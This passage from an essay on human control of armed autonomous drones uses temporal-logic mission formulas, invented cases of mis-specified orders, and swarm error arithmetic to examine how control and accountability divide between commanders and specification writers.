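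Simple limits are the strongest reply to the sceptic. If a specification has the form G ¬z ∧ ψ, where z means that the drone is in the zone and ψ stands for all the other rules, every trace that satisfies the specification also satisfies G ¬z. No mistake in ψ can therefore permit the drone to enter the zone, and if ψ requires it to enter, synthesis fails. A commander who understands only G ¬z still knows one thing the drone may not do, however complicated the other rules are.

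This works only under certain conditions:

- The limit must be joined to the other rules by "and", not placed inside an "until". Software can check for this.
- The planner must not relax the limit when it cannot find a route.
- The map and sensors must make z true whenever the drone is in the zone.

A commander could approve a short list of such limits, for example G ¬z, G(r → a), G(c → ¬r) and a maximum flight time. These might provide all the control the commander needs when the drone flies over an empty firing range, but a drone over a town could obey them all and still attack the wrong building. The sceptic's objection therefore applies to complicated rules that nobody has tested independently, but not to limits that the commander understands.

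### Four cases

The invented cases below separate two questions: whether anyone controls the drone, and who has to answer for what happens.

| Case | Order | Approved formula | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky formula | No release until authorised | (¬r) W a | The author thinks U and W are interchangeable and happens to write W. No authorisation comes, and the drone never fires. |
| Unread formula | Release only under a current authorisation | G(r → a) | Staff write the correct formula, and the commander approves it without reading it. |
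| Wrong formula, good summary | Release only under a current authorisation | (¬r) W a | The commander approves an English summary that repeats the order correctly. The drone fires after headquarters has withdrawn its authorisation. |
| Too cautious | No release until authorised | (G ¬r) W a | The commander thinks the drone can fire once authorised. Authorisation arrives during the mission, but the formula still forbids any release. |

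If the drone does what the commander meant only because the formula's author guessed correctly, it is hard to call this control. Devitt's 2021 chapter describes an archer whose arrow hits the bullseye because of a gust of wind rather than skill. She writes that targeting "should not be accidental, lucky, or superficial". Here, nobody would have noticed if the author had written U instead. Control therefore requires both that the formula match the intention and that it come from a process that would probably have caught a mismatch. If a colleague had tested the formula on a mission in which no authorisation was given, it would no longer matter that the author had guessed.

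Because the guess was right, nobody has any harm to answer for. But the author and the commander took the same risk as if it had been wrong, and a review of the results alone would leave the procedure unchanged.

If the staff understand both the order and the formula but the commander has not read the formula, the staff have control. Whether the commander shares it depends on what they did before approving the formula. A commander who chose competent staff, asked what happens if the authorisation lapses and saw the test results has exercised judgement without reading any logic, unlike one who signs whatever arrives. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* reports that a US delegation made a similar point about weapons operators, saying that someone "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little or no judgement.

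The commander is answerable in both versions. According to Small Wars Journal's *Commandership*, commanders may delegate authority but remain responsible. If the formula had been wrong, the staff who wrote it would also have been answerable.

**The wrong formula with a good summary.** This commander read carefully and made a real decision, but the drone followed a different rule. Nobody controlled the late release, because nobody knew that the formula allowed it. In her 2023 chapter, Devitt argues that misleading or insufficient information can undermine the validity of a directive, just as it can undermine the validity of a patient's consent. The people who prepared the summary, or who adopted an untested system for producing it, would bear the most responsibility. The commander would share it if they had ignored a warning or skipped an easy check.

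A commander who cannot properly understand a system may still take the blame for it, becoming what Devitt, using an existing term, calls a "moral crumple zone". Writing the specification in structured English reduces this risk, although the commander could still misread it.

A formula that is too cautious still forbids everything the commander wanted to forbid, so the commander keeps the kind of control that matters most to civilians. But the commander cannot make the drone do what they intended, and if a patrol is counting on its support, soldiers may die. Devitt argues that commanders must take responsibility for inaction as well as action, and asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat nearby if doing so would reveal its position. In the drone's case, the commander and whoever wrote the formula would have to answer to the patrol.

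For an armed drone, wrongly holding fire is usually a safer error than wrongly firing. But a drone that defends a hospital against incoming rockets endangers civilians if it wrongly holds fire.

### Dividing responsibility between commander and specialist

Just Security describes control as a chain of judgements by designers, commanders and operators, none of whom bears all the responsibility. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law likewise treats human control as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. GIGA argues instead that spreading responsibility creates an "accountability void", because no single person understands or controls the system enough to be legally culpable.

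For mission specifications, this gap is most likely to appear between the order and the formula. If nobody is assigned to compare the two, the commander and the specialist can each reasonably believe that the other has done it.

One way to close the gap would be to divide the duties as follows:

- The commander answers for the order, the simple limits, and the verdicts on a set of example missions.
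- The specialist answers for a formula that gives the same verdicts, and for telling the commander about any situation the order did not cover.
- Whoever chose the translation software and the tests answers for their reliability.

Devitt's directive would record some of this. It would distinguish the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised, and set out what the system must log for later review.

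The commander keeps overall responsibility even when the work is divided. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. But it seems fair to hold commanders answerable for a formula only if they had enough time to question it and the authority to send it back.

### One error in every drone

A wrong formula is more dangerous in a swarm because every drone may follow it. Devitt points out in a 2021 chapter that an error in an autonomous weapon could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies. She expects people to demand far greater competence from such weapons than from a human in the same conditions.

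Suppose 40 human crews receive the same order and each has an independent 10% chance of misreading it, while 40 drones share one formula that has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| | 40 independent crews | 40 drones with one formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average number in error | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that none is in error | 1.5% | 90% |
| Chance that all are in error | Almost zero | 10% |

The swarm is much more likely than the crews to make no errors at all, but it can also fail completely. The contrast would be smaller in practice, because real crews can share a misunderstanding too. When only a few crews are wrong, the others may notice something odd. When the swarm fails, there is no correct drone to compare the others with. A single correction can fix every drone if it reaches them in time.

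A formula that is right for one drone can also be wrong for a swarm. If every drone receives the correct formula for "Release exactly once", 40 drones must make 40 releases. An author might try to fix this by redefining r as "at least one drone releases a weapon". The formula then allows releases at only one moment, but all 40 drones may fire at that moment. The author could rule this out by forbidding each pair of drones from firing together, which takes 780 conditions.

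Authorisations raise a similar problem. If the proposition a does not specify a drone or a target, an authorisation meant for one drone lifts the restriction (¬r) W a for all 40.

In a 2023 chapter, Devitt suggests running swarms at high speed in simulation and showing people the results before deployment. This could reveal such errors to a commander who has never seen the formula. But the simulation would have to look for the worst mission the formula allows, because the planner might otherwise happen to choose one in which only a single drone fires.
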